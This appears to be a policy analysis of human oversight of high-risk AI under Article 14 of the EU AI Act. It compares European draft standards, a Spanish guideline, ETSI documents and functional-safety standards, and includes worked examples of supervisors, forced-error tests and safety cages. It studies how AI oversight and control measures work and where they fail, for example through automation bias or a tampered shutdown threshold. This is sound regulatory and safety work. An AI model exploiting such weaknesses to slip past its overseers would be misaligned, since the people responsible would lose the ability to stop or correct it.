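But the provider may have less choice than the headings suggest. In the logging draft, some requirements depend on the kind of harm. If harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The oversight draft could contain a similar rule that would not appear in its table of contents, for instance that retrospective review is not enough where harm is irreversible.

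The infeasibility clause is even harder to judge, and it matters most for functional safety. When nobody can step in on time, the clause might let the provider use an automatic safeguard instead, perhaps with a required level of reliability. Or it might require the provider to slow the system down. Both readings fit the heading. Judging by the page numbers, the clause takes up about a page at most, which leaves little room for a method of grading safeguards. There is also no separate heading for limits that people set in advance, such as the bank's €20,000 ceiling, though the clauses on risk management may cover them.

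The choice of oversight measure also depends on the companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, providers must establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. So the company that sells the loan tool would set the threshold, assess the risk against it and then pick the oversight measure. It must document all this, but a lenient threshold would still justify light supervision. The companion draft is also contested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counted more than 400 requests for reconsideration in April.

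That paper proposes varying the level of oversight within a single system. It argues that a credit score close to the cut-off needs closer human attention than a clear case because the outcome is more likely to be wrong. Alert-triggered intervention could work this way. The paper also argues that Article 14 requires such case-by-case grading, which seems more than the word "commensurate" can support.

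### The international guidance

JTC 21 has adopted some international standards as European ones. The nearest candidate on oversight is ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems. The draft went out in November 2025, and national bodies voted on it until 19 February 2026.

It can't replace the European standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes it as informative, so following it would not give a presumption of conformity. The paper also says that its scope assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That fits the bank's clerk, with one file and one score in front of her, but not a group of AI agents that pass tasks to each other. As written, the European draft seems to apply more widely, since continuous monitoring need not involve separate outputs.

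### The Spanish guideline

While providers wait for the standard, the most concrete public advice is a guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The guideline came out of a Spanish pilot project for testing AI systems under supervision and was last revised on 10 December 2025. It is not binding and predates the July 2026 amendment.

Under the guideline, the provider should build an interface that each kind of user can understand. In the guideline's example of a system for granting social aid, officials see how accurate the predictions are and how similar families fared, technicians see the same information in technical terms, and a family whose application fails learns the reasons and what would have changed the result. The deployer should set up a governance structure with trained staff, and an evaluation has to show that the training worked. The system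 must have an immediate off switch, whatever its level of autonomy, and must record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided.

AESIA is stricter than Article 14 about keeping a human in the loop. It usually recommends one for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high, and does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In both of its worked examples, a person approves each result. An official confirms the amount of aid, and a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient receives it. The insulin example works only because the imagined pump can delay a dose until the doctor approves it. If the pump adjusted its dose every few minutes, a doctor would have to stay with the patient all night.

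AESIA's objection also relies on a narrow definition of a human on the loop as someone who intervenes after the action. The supervisor who can hold back a letter during a ten-minute delay can intervene before it is sent, without approving every letter. The guideline does not account for this kind of oversight, and the concern about irreversible harm mostly does not apply to it.

AESIA and the European draft also differ on who chooses how a system is overseen. AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer and expects the provider to supply the technical means. The European draft, written mainly for providers, covers the selection of oversight measures in its risk-management clauses. If the standard leaves that choice to the provider, a bank that follows AESIA's advice may find that its loan tool has no mode for approving letters one by one.

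### Planting errors to test an overseer

AESIA's measures include a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. In the social aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to mark the error and give the right range.

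The bank could do the same with its clerk. Suppose it prepares 200 realistic loan files in a test environment and plants a wrong recommendation in 20 of them. The clerk catches 12 of the 20, a detection rate of 60%, and wrongly objects to 9 of the 180 sound recommendations, a false alarm rate of 5%. The bank needs both figures because a clerk could catch every error by objecting to every recommendation, or avoid all false alarms by approving every one.

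Twenty planted errors, however, are too few for the bank to estimate the clerk's detection rate precisely. With 12 of the 20 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. To narrow it to five points either side, the bank would need about 370 planted errors. At one error in ten files, that means 3,700 files, or more than twelve working days at the clerk's usual pace of 300 a day.

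The test may also overstate how well she catches errors, because she knows it is a test and every tenth file contains an error, whereas a good tool might make one in a hundred. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This precaution is sensible for insulin. For loan letters, a bank could perhaps plant errors in live work if separate software held back every letter that contained one, but someone would have to make sure this software never failed.

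### The stop button on the checklist

The wider problem is checking whether a provider or deployer complies with the oversight rules. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist of items such as training for the overseer and a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct those outputs accurately.

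A checklist takes little effort, but it can confirm that the stop button exists without showing that anyone would press it in time. Suppose a data fault makes the loan tool refuse everyone from one postcode, and the refusal letters go out after ten minutes. The bank could stage this fault in a test environment with twelve supervisors. If only five halted the tool within ten minutes, the bank would pass the checklist and still send out wrongful refusals on most shifts when the fault occurred.

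Langer and his colleagues acknowledge that such experiments require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies before the results are reliable. Findings from one setting may not apply to another. For example, someone watching an autonomous vehicle needs sustained attention, while someone reviewing credit scores may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

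Neither method works well for some requirements. To measure whether an overseer catches unfair refusals, the tester has to know which refusals are unfair, but fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The paper warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if a company justifies it after the fact. Small firms without a compliance department would not know how much oversight was enough, and some might give up on using AI.

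The proposal is to combine the approaches and run an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems right but incomplete, because a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong, as with the stop button. It would be safer to decide when an experiment is necessary by how severe the harm could be.

JTC 21 does not seem to have replied to the paper publicly. The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, along with the clauses on reaction time and overload, so the drafters were evidently aware of the problem. But the testing clause shares page 21 with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic. That is enough space to require a test, but hardly enough to specify, for every kind of high-risk system, how many errors to plant, how to recruit the overseers and what score counts as a pass.

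More specific standards could supply those details. *Lost in Vagueness* finds the general standards insufficient for robustness and proposes linking them to more detailed specifications. The same approach would suit oversight, because a reaction time that is reasonable for a loan refusal is of no use for a surgical robot. Until such specifications exist, each provider will probably have to design its own test and defend it to the authorities.

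## What ETSI says about human oversight

The CEN and CENELEC draft has a clause on cases where nobody can intervene in time, but the heading does not make clear what a provider must do instead. ETSI had suggested functional safety as a possible answer in May 2025. The suggestion is three sentences in one row of a table, and ETSI does not seem to have published anything that develops it. Its other documents on AI cover parts of human oversight, such as logging and explanations, but do not show how an automatic safeguard could do some of an overseer's work.

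### Three sentences in a table

ETSI (2025) published the table in TR 104 065, a technical report that compares the AI Act with ETSI's own work to find gaps. One column summarises each article of the Act, and the next lists ETSI work that might help people comply. For Article 14, the summary repeats paragraph 1 but leaves out the other four, including the link to risk and autonomy and the five abilities that overseers need.

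The next column makes three claims, in 68 words altogether:

- Article 14 "may inhibit the placement on the market" of some autonomous systems, particularly AI agents.
- Functional safety may allow companies to deploy such systems without the direct involvement of a human in the loop, under "reasonable oversight by natural persons".
- The use of functional safety in AI is "an item of open study in ETSI".

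The row on human oversight reads more like a note about future work than a finding. ETSI gives no method, definition or citation for any of these claims. The report's list of terms doesn't include functional safety, and none of its 38 references is a functional safety standard. Other rows are more specific. ETSI names four of its own documents for risk management under Article 9, for example, but none for human oversight, although later tables link several of its publications to Article 14.

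### Would Article 14 keep autonomous systems off the market?

ETSI seems to assume that Article 14 requires a human in the loop, since it offers a way to do without one. The article does not require one outside biometric identification. If a mandatory human in the loop were the only obstacle to reaching the market, most autonomous systems would not need functional safety to get there.

The claim could still be true for other reasons. Article 14 requires that people be able to override and stop the system. That is very hard if its actions are too fast to follow or impossible to reverse, and some tasks have no safe stopping point. A hospital that halts a transfer of patient records halfway may leave doctors with incomplete files. A provider has to solve these problems whether or not the law requires a person to approve each action.

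"Inhibit" could also mean discourage rather than forbid. A company that cannot tell how much oversight the authorities will expect may keep its product out of the EU, even if the product would have been lawful. This is plausible, because neither the harmonised standard nor the Commission's guidance on Article 14 is ready. But functional safety would reduce this uncertainty only if the standard or guidance recognised it.

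On either reading, the claim covers only high-risk systems. Article 14 applies to an AI agent that screens job applicants but not to one that books business trips, because booking trips is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. ETSI gives no example of a system that the article would keep out. It could not have named one that the authorities had already rejected, because the article did not yet apply.

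### What functional safety would have to replace

The claim that functional safety "may allow" deployment could be about engineering or about law. The engineering claim is familiar. A machine with reliable protective functions needs less watching, so lift doors, for example, operate without an attendant. The legal claim would be that a provider who applies functional safety can meet Article 14 with less human involvement. ETSI cites no provision for this and doesn't mention the best support for it, which would be Article 14(3), which lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and Recital 73, which mentions constraints that the system cannot override.

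The claim also holds only if designers have identified the hazard in advance and given the system a way to detect it, and if there is a safe state to move to. Suppose the provider of the loan tool adds a function that halts all letters when the tool refuses ten applicants in a row from the same postcode. If the tool normally refuses 30% of applicants, and applications are independent, it would refuse any given ten in a row by chance about once in 170,000 times. Such a run would be good evidence of a fault, like the one that made the tool refuse everyone from one postcode. With a limit of five, the function would react sooner, but any given five applications in a row would trigger it by chance about once in 400 times, so a bank with thousands of applicants would soon have many false alarms.

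The function would probably detect a postcode fault faster than a supervisor could. But it would miss a single freelancer wrongly refused because the tool misread their income, since it reacts only to a run of ten refusals. It would also miss any fault nobody had thought to look for. Somebody still has to find these errors, and ETSI does not specify who, when or with what information. ETSI's entry for Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, is "Not directly applicable". That is understandable for a body that writes technical standards, but someone would still have to appoint the "natural persons" in its suggestion.

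In *AI Security Standards*, a set of slides for a workshop on 8 May, the chair of the ETSI committee that wrote the report expects that AI "will need to police itself", much as software already protects other software (Cadzow, 2025). Such a program could be a good safeguard for the loan tool, though not its overseer under Article 14. Cadzow also notes that ethics cannot be turned into simple right or wrong answers. He does not apply this to functional safety, but a safety function needs such an answer because it has to either trigger or not. It could trigger after ten refusals in a row, but it could not trigger on an unfair refusal unless somebody had first settled what counts as unfair.

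### "Reasonable" and "effective" oversight

ETSI quotes the Act's phrase "effectively overseen" in one column and writes "reasonable oversight" in the next, without explaining the change. Article 14 uses "reasonably" only in the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", not to describe oversight.

Lawyers usually call conduct reasonable if people did what one could fairly expect of them, given the cost and the circumstances. Whether oversight is effective depends on what the overseers can achieve. Suppose the loan tool sends 10,000 letters an hour and the bank employs two trained supervisors, as many as any of its competitors. Some people would call that reasonable. But each supervisor has about 0.7 seconds per letter, so the supervisors will miss nearly all the mistakes unless something picks out the doubtful letters.

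ETSI may have meant "reasonable" as shorthand for the Act's words "commensurate" and "appropriate and proportionate". These words limit what a provider has to do. For example, a provider could argue that alerts for borderline cases are enough for a tool that only handles small loans. But the words qualify the measures, and the purpose of the measures is still effective oversight. The provider could not defend oversight that catches almost nothing on the grounds that better oversight would have cost more.

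The choice of word also affects what evidence a company would collect. A staffing plan and training records might be enough to show that a bank's oversight is reasonable, but not that it is effective.

Functional safety might make the stricter standard easier to meet. If automatic functions deal with the fast, well-defined faults, supervisors can concentrate on the cases that need judgement, which may be few enough to handle properly. This is probably the best version of ETSI's idea, and it does not require replacing "effective" with "reasonable".

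### How much weight the report carries

TR 104 065 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ETSI describes its content as indicative and says it may have overlooked some standards. TC SAI, the committee that produced the report, specialises in securing AI against attacks and misuse, which is a different field from functional safety.

ETSI also had no part in the official work on standards for the Act. Cadzow's slides state that ETSI "has not been invited" to respond to the Commission's request. According to the report, the committee had started no other work aimed specifically at the Act, and ETSI was not preparing harmonised standards for it.

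ETSI's ideas could still reach the official standard. An agreement allows its experts to attend related meetings of JTC 21, and ETSI sees nothing to stop JTC 21 from citing its documents. There is no public sign that ETSI's experts have proposed functional safety to JTC 21.

### What became of the open study

According to Cadzow's slides, the "open study" at the time consisted of a new technical report, marked "PROPOSED", on applying functional safety in the development of AI systems. Its aim was to identify what AI developers should do so that their products stay functionally safe once in use. It would describe the core measures of functional safety and how they work alongside the committee's security principles.

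The description does not mention human oversight. A report that met this aim could explain how to build a reliable shutdown without addressing whether the shutdown lets a bank use fewer supervisors.

Combining safety with security would still be useful, because a safety function only helps if nobody can tamper with it. Someone who broke into the loan tool could raise the limit from ten refusals to ten thousand. The function would then never trigger, but the supervisors might still rely on it.

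A web search found no published version of the report. The committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, shows four recent documents: one on computing platforms for AI, two on reporting AI incidents and one on harm from generative AI. In May 2025, all three subjects were on the same list as the functional safety proposal. The committee's flyer, ETSI's *TC SAI Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the safety impacts of AI among its subjects but does not mention functional safety.

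Neither the page nor the flyer lists all of the committee's work, so the committee may still be drafting the report. It may also have dropped the idea. For now, a provider who wants to rely on ETSI's suggestion has only the three sentences.

### Human responsibility in the security standard

ETSI's most formal provisions on human oversight are in a cybersecurity standard. ETSI developed it from a British code of practice and first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. That version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), already included Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems".

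In December 2025 the specification became a European standard, EN 304 223, after a vote by the national standards bodies. According to the Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), these bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

In the European standard, ETSI (2025) divides Principle 4 into five provisions. They address developers, who create or adapt AI systems, and system operators, who run them. For the loan tool, these are the software company and the bank. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet, and "should" marks a recommendation. Only one of the five is a requirement:

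| Provision | Strength | Content | Nearest part of Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.4-1 | should | Developers and/or operators build in and maintain capabilities that enable human oversight | Paragraph 1 |
| 5.1.4-2 | should | Developers make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for | Paragraph 4(c), on interpreting the output |
| 5.1.4-3 | shall | Where human oversight is a risk control, developers and/or operators design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through it | Paragraph 3, on oversight measures |
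| 5.1.4-4 | should | Developers verify that the system contains the security controls specified by whoever is responsible for the data | None |
| 5.1.4-5 | should | Developers and operators tell users which uses are prohibited | Paragraph 2, on foreseeable misuse |

ETSI's first provision only recommends building in the means of oversight, while Article 14 of the Act requires it for high-risk systems. The software company could therefore follow the standard and still breach the Act by selling a loan tool that nobody can halt. ETSI's weaker wording is defensible because the standard covers all kinds of AI systems, and a strict duty would make little sense for a spam filter.

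The one requirement applies only if a company uses human oversight to control a risk. Otherwise, the company has nothing to design or verify. However, the Act treats oversight of high-risk systems as a way to prevent or reduce risks, so a provider who follows the standard would find it hard to avoid the requirement.

The requirement to "verify" in this provision could be demanding. If the loan tool holds each letter for ten minutes, the company would have to check that the delay works and that the hold button stops a letter even in the last second. But the provision covers *technical* measures, so the company probably does not have to test whether a supervisor would press the button.

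Some of the standard's other provisions are closer to functional safety than Principle 4 is. The standard requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand unexpected inputs and system failures. They must also give a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. The loan tool, for example, might be allowed to read an applicant's payment history but not to change it. This limits the damage from an error even if nobody notices the error.

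Operators should also be able to restore a "known good state". This differs from a safe state, because restoring last week's version of the loan tool does nothing for the people the faulty version refused. ETSI also doesn't specify how often any of these safeguards may fail, which is the first thing a functional safety engineer would ask.

ETSI also links Article 14 to Principle 12, on monitoring. Operators shall log what the system and its users do. They should analyse these logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, and watch for sudden or gradual changes in performance. The bank must therefore keep a log to follow the standard, but ETSI only recommends reading it for signs that the tool has gone wrong.

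### Keeping records of fast decisions

Anyone who wants to correct a decision afterwards needs a record of it. In TS 104 224, a March 2025 technical specification on making AI systems explainable and open to inspection, ETSI (2025) warns that some systems decide so fast that storing detailed evidence of every decision could overload them. It therefore advises against such detailed records and asks instead that the rationale for a decision be clear.

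Alongside this advice, the specification requires that the documentation identify which events the system logs and that each log record contain enough information to show what triggered the event. ETSI recommends that a record also include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved.

Whether detailed records would overload a system depends on how often it creates them. If each record takes up a megabyte, the loan tool would produce 10 gigabytes an hour at 10,000 decisions an hour, which a bank can easily store. A car that assesses its surroundings 100 times a second would produce 360 gigabytes per hour of driving, so the case for selective logging is much stronger for the car.

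Selective logging could make oversight of the loan tool worse. An applicant may ask why the tool refused her, and to reverse the refusal, the bank needs to know which data and software version led to it. If the tool logs only unusual events, a wrong refusal that looks ordinary may leave no record. The bank could avoid this by keeping a short record of every decision and a detailed one for borderline cases. This would be compatible with ETSI's advice, which concerns only detailed records.

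The same specification could help overseers understand a system's limits. It requires designers to define and publish the system's expected accuracy, and recommends two measures for this. Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant cases that it finds. In ETSI's example, 120 people are entitled to enter through a door with face recognition. The door admits 100 people, 98 of whom are entitled to enter, so its precision is 98% but its recall is 82% (98 of 120). A guard who knows only the precision would not expect the door to turn away nearly one in five of the people entitled to enter.

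ETSI also expects the documentation to describe how a system communicates with people in natural language, especially when it cannot process its data to a known state. This might support a design in which the system hands difficult cases to a person, but ETSI does not require one. It also warns in TR 104 065 that following one of its specifications does not guarantee compliance with the related article of the Act.

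### Checking compliance continuously

Even a good test of the overseers becomes outdated when the system or the staff change. On 27 January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuously checking whether an AI system still meets its requirements. It comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods and is based on the premise that a one-time audit is not enough for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. Under it, a company translates its legal duties into metrics and collects evidence automatically, so that it can detect a breach as it happens.

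The announcement lists safety, security, transparency and governance among the subjects of such checks, but not human oversight. The method could still be useful there. For example, the bank could measure how long its supervisors take to deal with an alert. If an update doubled the number of alerts and the typical response time rose from three minutes to eleven, most interventions would come too late, because the letters go out after ten minutes. A continuous check would reveal this within hours, whereas a yearly audit might miss it for months.

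Such a metric can also mislead, because a supervisor who dismisses every alert unread would have an excellent response time.

### The human-factors plan of 2023

In February 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, ETSI planned to write requirements on how people use and control AI systems, along with test procedures that manufacturers could use to document compliance. ETSI's White Paper 52, *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* (Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, 2023), set out this plan and listed only two ETSI documents as relevant to Article 14. One described a system architecture for networks, and the other was a draft guide to designing and testing automatic network functions.

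The requirements were to cover the whole period of use, from the information buyers receive beforehand to the system's safe decommissioning. They would include, for example, how a person aborts a command the system has misunderstood. Where people and AI systems work as a team, each should be able to predict and redirect the other's actions. Everyone should also know how automated the machine is. The white paper gives the example of farmers, who may work with some harvesting machines that are fully automated and others that sometimes need a person to step in.

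Mueck and colleagues also considered what happens when a system needs human help. A partly automated car may give the driver only a few seconds to understand what is going on and take back control. The white paper suggests using alertness detection to make sure that drivers, and operators in control rooms, are ready. A simple version for a loan tool could hold back all letters while no supervisor is at the screen. These automatic functions make sure that a person can oversee the system, rather than taking the person's place.

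The white paper comes closer than TR 104 065 to explaining when a system can do without a human in the loop. It says that how much a person must contribute "depends on the maturity of the technology", meaning how safely and effectively it can operate, and on the level of automation it supports. It also mentions a trade-off between risk to people and damage to equipment, as with machines that clear landmines. For the remaining risk, it refers to ISO 25119, a standard on safety-related control systems in farm machinery.

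Cadzow and others writing for ETSI had already connected the human in the loop with a functional safety standard two years before TR 104 065. Their argument is sensible in that people can step back from a machine that has proved itself, but the duty in Article 14 still applies to a mature system. If Bauer is right that overseers lose their skill when a system rarely fails, keeping them competent may take more effort as the system matures.

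ETSI does not seem to have published the planned requirements or test procedures. The part on new work in ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Human Factors (HF) Activity Report 2023* begins with a standard on accessibility. The same committee's flyer, *TC HF Human Factors* (2026), lists accessibility and age verification as its highlights of the previous year and does not mention oversight of AI.

The most likely explanation is that the Commission's request went to CEN and CENELEC instead of ETSI. According to the white paper, all three European standards bodies were expected to help implement the Act, but three months later CEN and CENELEC accepted the request without ETSI.

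## How functional safety works and what ISO and IEC say about applying it to AI

ETSI suggested functional safety without giving a method, but engineers have had one for decades. The main source is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide standards for electrical engineering. It covers protective systems built from electronics and software in any industry, and some industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for chemical plants and refineries. The current edition, the second, dates from 2010. A third was in progress in May 2026, according to *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy* (Belliardi, 2026), a set of slides by the secretary of the IEC committee on industrial automation.

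### From a hazard to a number

The method starts with the ways a piece of equipment can hurt someone. Suppose a chemical plant lets an AI system control the heating of a reactor, which is a closed steel vessel. Engineers list the hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. One hazard is that the controller overheats the reactor until it bursts. The engineers estimate that the controller would start to overheat the reactor 0.5 times a year. They call each such event a demand, because the protection must respond to it.

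Next, the engineers set a tolerable rate of harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI known as TR 5469, describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The figure is therefore a judgement. If the engineers choose 0.0001 bursts per vessel a year, or one in 10,000 years, a company with 100 such vessels would expect one burst in a century.

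If every unstopped overheating bursts the vessel, the protection may fail on no more than one in 5,000 demands (0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002).

IEC 61508 gives engineers an order of priority for reducing risk, which TR 5469 repeats: safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A heater too weak to reach the dangerous temperature would be a safer design, because it removes the hazard. Functional safety is part of the second step. An instruction in the manual telling the supervisor to stay alert is information for users, so it comes last.

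Suppose the plant cannot use a weaker heater and gives the whole task to one automatic safety function. When the vessel reaches 180°C, a separate unit closes the steam valve and keeps the cooling water running. The safe state is steam off and cooling on. Cutting all power would be dangerous because the reaction produces its own heat and needs the cooling water.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that face no more than one demand a year, the levels are these:

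| Level | Average probability of failing on a demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor's limit of 0.0002 falls within SIL 3. But each level spans a factor of ten, so a SIL 3 rating alone doesn't show that the shutdown meets the limit. A shutdown that failed on 0.0009 of demands would also count as SIL 3, yet it would allow 0.00045 bursts a year, more than four times the tolerable rate.

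For functions that face more frequent demands, the standard instead uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. This measure is relevant to AI systems that have problems every day.

### Broken parts and wrong designs

The engineers must then verify that the shutdown is as reliable as the calculation requires. A stuck valve may go unnoticed for months, because the fault has no effect until the valve is needed. For a simple chain of sensor, logic unit and valve, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. If the chain has one such failure in 1,000 years and the plant tests it annually, the probability is 0.0005, which is too high. Testing every 20 weeks lowers it to just below 0.0002.

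This formula works for random hardware failures, such as corrosion or a burnt-out circuit. These failures occur at unpredictable times but at fairly steady rates, which engineers can estimate from experience with similar parts. Adding a second valve also reduces the risk. If each valve fails on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000.

Systematic faults are errors in the design, the software or the procedures. If a programmer enters the temperature limit in Fahrenheit where the unit expects Celsius, the unit will wait for 356°C on every demand, and so will a second unit with the same program. Testing for worn parts doesn't remove the fault, so somebody has to correct the program.

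IEC 61508 controls systematic faults mainly by recommending methods of specification, programming, review and testing, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). So the "SIL 3" label on software mostly describes how carefully people developed it, not a failure rate measured over thousands of years of operation.

### What an operator is worth

A person can also be part of the protection. The definition of functional safety in IEC 61508 includes "other risk reduction measures", which ISO/IEC read as covering non-technical functions. For example, an alarm could sound in the control room when the reactor reaches 170°C, and an operator could then close the steam valve by hand.

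If the operator misses one demand in ten, 0.05 demands a year reach the automatic shutdown. The shutdown may then fail on at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002 of them, which requires SIL 2, one level lower than without an operator. If she misses half, 0.25 demands a year reach the shutdown and it may fail on at most 0.0004 of them, which requires SIL 3, the same level as without an operator.

Process plants have conventions for how much risk reduction to attribute to an operator. A common method is layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of independent safeguards, much as in this example. A 2001 guidebook on the method from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, typically assumes that an operator fails one time in ten if the signal is clear, the action is simple and well documented, and there are at least ten minutes to respond. IEC 61511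 also allows no more than a tenfold risk reduction for protection that runs through the plant's ordinary control system, as many alarms do.

These conditions exclude many people who oversee AI systems. The clerk who approves 300 loan files a day gets no alarm and has a minute and a half for each complex judgement. Her employer therefore cannot use the process-industry figure to assume that she misses only one error in ten.

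The plant can test its operator with realistic surprise drills. If she handles 29 of them without a miss, the plant can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than one in ten. The drills are especially important because real overheating happens only once every two years, which gives her little practice.

Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the operator and the shutdown fail independently. Suppose both rely on the same temperature sensor, and this sensor causes half of the shutdown's failures. When the sensor reads too low, the shutdown does nothing and the operator sees nothing wrong. If the shutdown fails on 0.002 of demands, both fail together on 0.002 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0011 of demands. The vessel would burst 0.00055 times a year, more than five times the tolerable rate.

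The operator must also be independent of whatever caused the demand. If the AI controller has the wrong temperature and also supplies the figures on her screen, her screen will be wrong too when she should step in. Her response may also depend on the shutdown, because once she trusts it to catch every overheating, she may stop hurrying to answer the alarm. This automation bias can raise the share of demands she misses from one in ten to half.

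A person can even add risk. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road. The driver cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. TR 5469 suggests helping human supervisors with a simulation that predicts the outcome of each option, but warns that a human in the loop sometimes does not reduce the risk to a suitable level.

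### Where the AI sits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. They wrote it because the established functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some forbade its use. The report covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and using AI to develop safety functions.

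The report proposes to sort each case in two ways. One is by how well engineers can check the technology:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it. A simple formula whose values an engineer set by hand would qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
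- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would be.

Deep neural networks usually fall into Class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them may be Class I.

The other way is by what the AI does. For the reactor, the usage levels could look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A neural network that decides when to close the steam valve |
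| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A program that reports worn sensors to the maintenance team |
| B1 | Only a development tool, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that drafts the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Only a development tool, with no automatic decisions | A program that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The AI controller, whose errors trigger the shutdown |
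| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A delivery planner on a separate network |

Class I technology can follow existing concepts at every level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. The report offers no solution for Class III at these levels, because ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published it. At level D, every class can rely on existing concepts. This is also the only level at which a system may keep learning while in use.

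The reactor's controller fits the report's own example of Level C, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Read literally, the scheme therefore offers no known solution for a Class III controller, even if a conventional shutdown guards it. One solution might be to make the shutdown so reliable that the calculation no longer depends on how often the controller fails.

This is possible with more reliable hardware. In the worst case, the controller pushes the vessel towards the danger zone all the time, so the vessel bursts as soon as the shutdown fails. The shutdown may therefore fail dangerously at most 0.0001 times a year, or about 0.00000001 times an hour. That is still SIL 3 on the hourly scale, though near its strict end. The hardware would have to be ten times as reliable as the chain that fails once in 1,000 years, but the plant would need no estimate of the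 AI's failure rate.

### Guarding a learned model with a simple monitor

ISO and IEC consider it better to build a system that stays safe after a failure than to rely only on improving the AI. TR 5469 describes three arrangements, which engineers can combine. A monitor can detect a problem and switch to a simpler controller or a safe action, such as turning off the power. A supervisory function, called a safety cage, can keep the AI's commands within fixed or changing limits. The system can also combine the outputs of several AI models by voting.

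The limits of a safety cage are hard to set. If the limits on the heater are too tight, the AI controller can only do what the limiter would have done anyway, so the plant gains nothing from it. If they are too loose, the cage reacts too late, because a hot vessel keeps heating for a while after the steam valve closes. For example, if the danger begins at 200°C and the temperature can rise another 20 degrees after the valve closes, the shutdown has to act at 180°C at the latest. Control theory has methods for calculating such limits in more complicated systems, but they tend to be cautious and restrict the AI more than necessary.

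A monitor can also check the AI model's inputs to detect those unlike the training data, on which nobody has tested the model's behaviour. This is hard when a model has many inputs, because each reading may look normal while the combination is new. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

A simple monitor is enough for the reactor because the hazard depends on one temperature. The monitor works regardless of why the AI controller turned up the heat. But if a robot must not hit people, the monitor has to recognise a person, and engineers may need another learned model for that. That model would be part of the safety function and so fall under level A1, which has the unsolved problems. TR 5469 allows AI-based monitors but recommends that engineers consider how independent they are from the main system.

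The safety specialist Ladkin (2024) concludes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive controllers. As Ladkin quotes it, the report describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin contrasts this with NASA test flights in which a neural network helped to fly a modified F-15. The network's output went into the commands to the control surfaces, and a wrong command could itself cause harm.

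The wording Ladkin quotes differs from the published text, which says that the knowledge is in the model's parameters and that safety depends on both the parameters and the model. This answers part of the criticism. The criticism also does little to undermine the guarding design, because Ladkin would put any safety function between the controller and the parts that carry out its commands, which is where a safety cage goes. It is more serious for networks that keep learning in flight, as some of NASA's did. TR 5469 accepts such learning only at level D, where the AI must be isolated from safety functions, and a network that helps to steer an aircraft hardly meets that condition.

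### From a report to requirements

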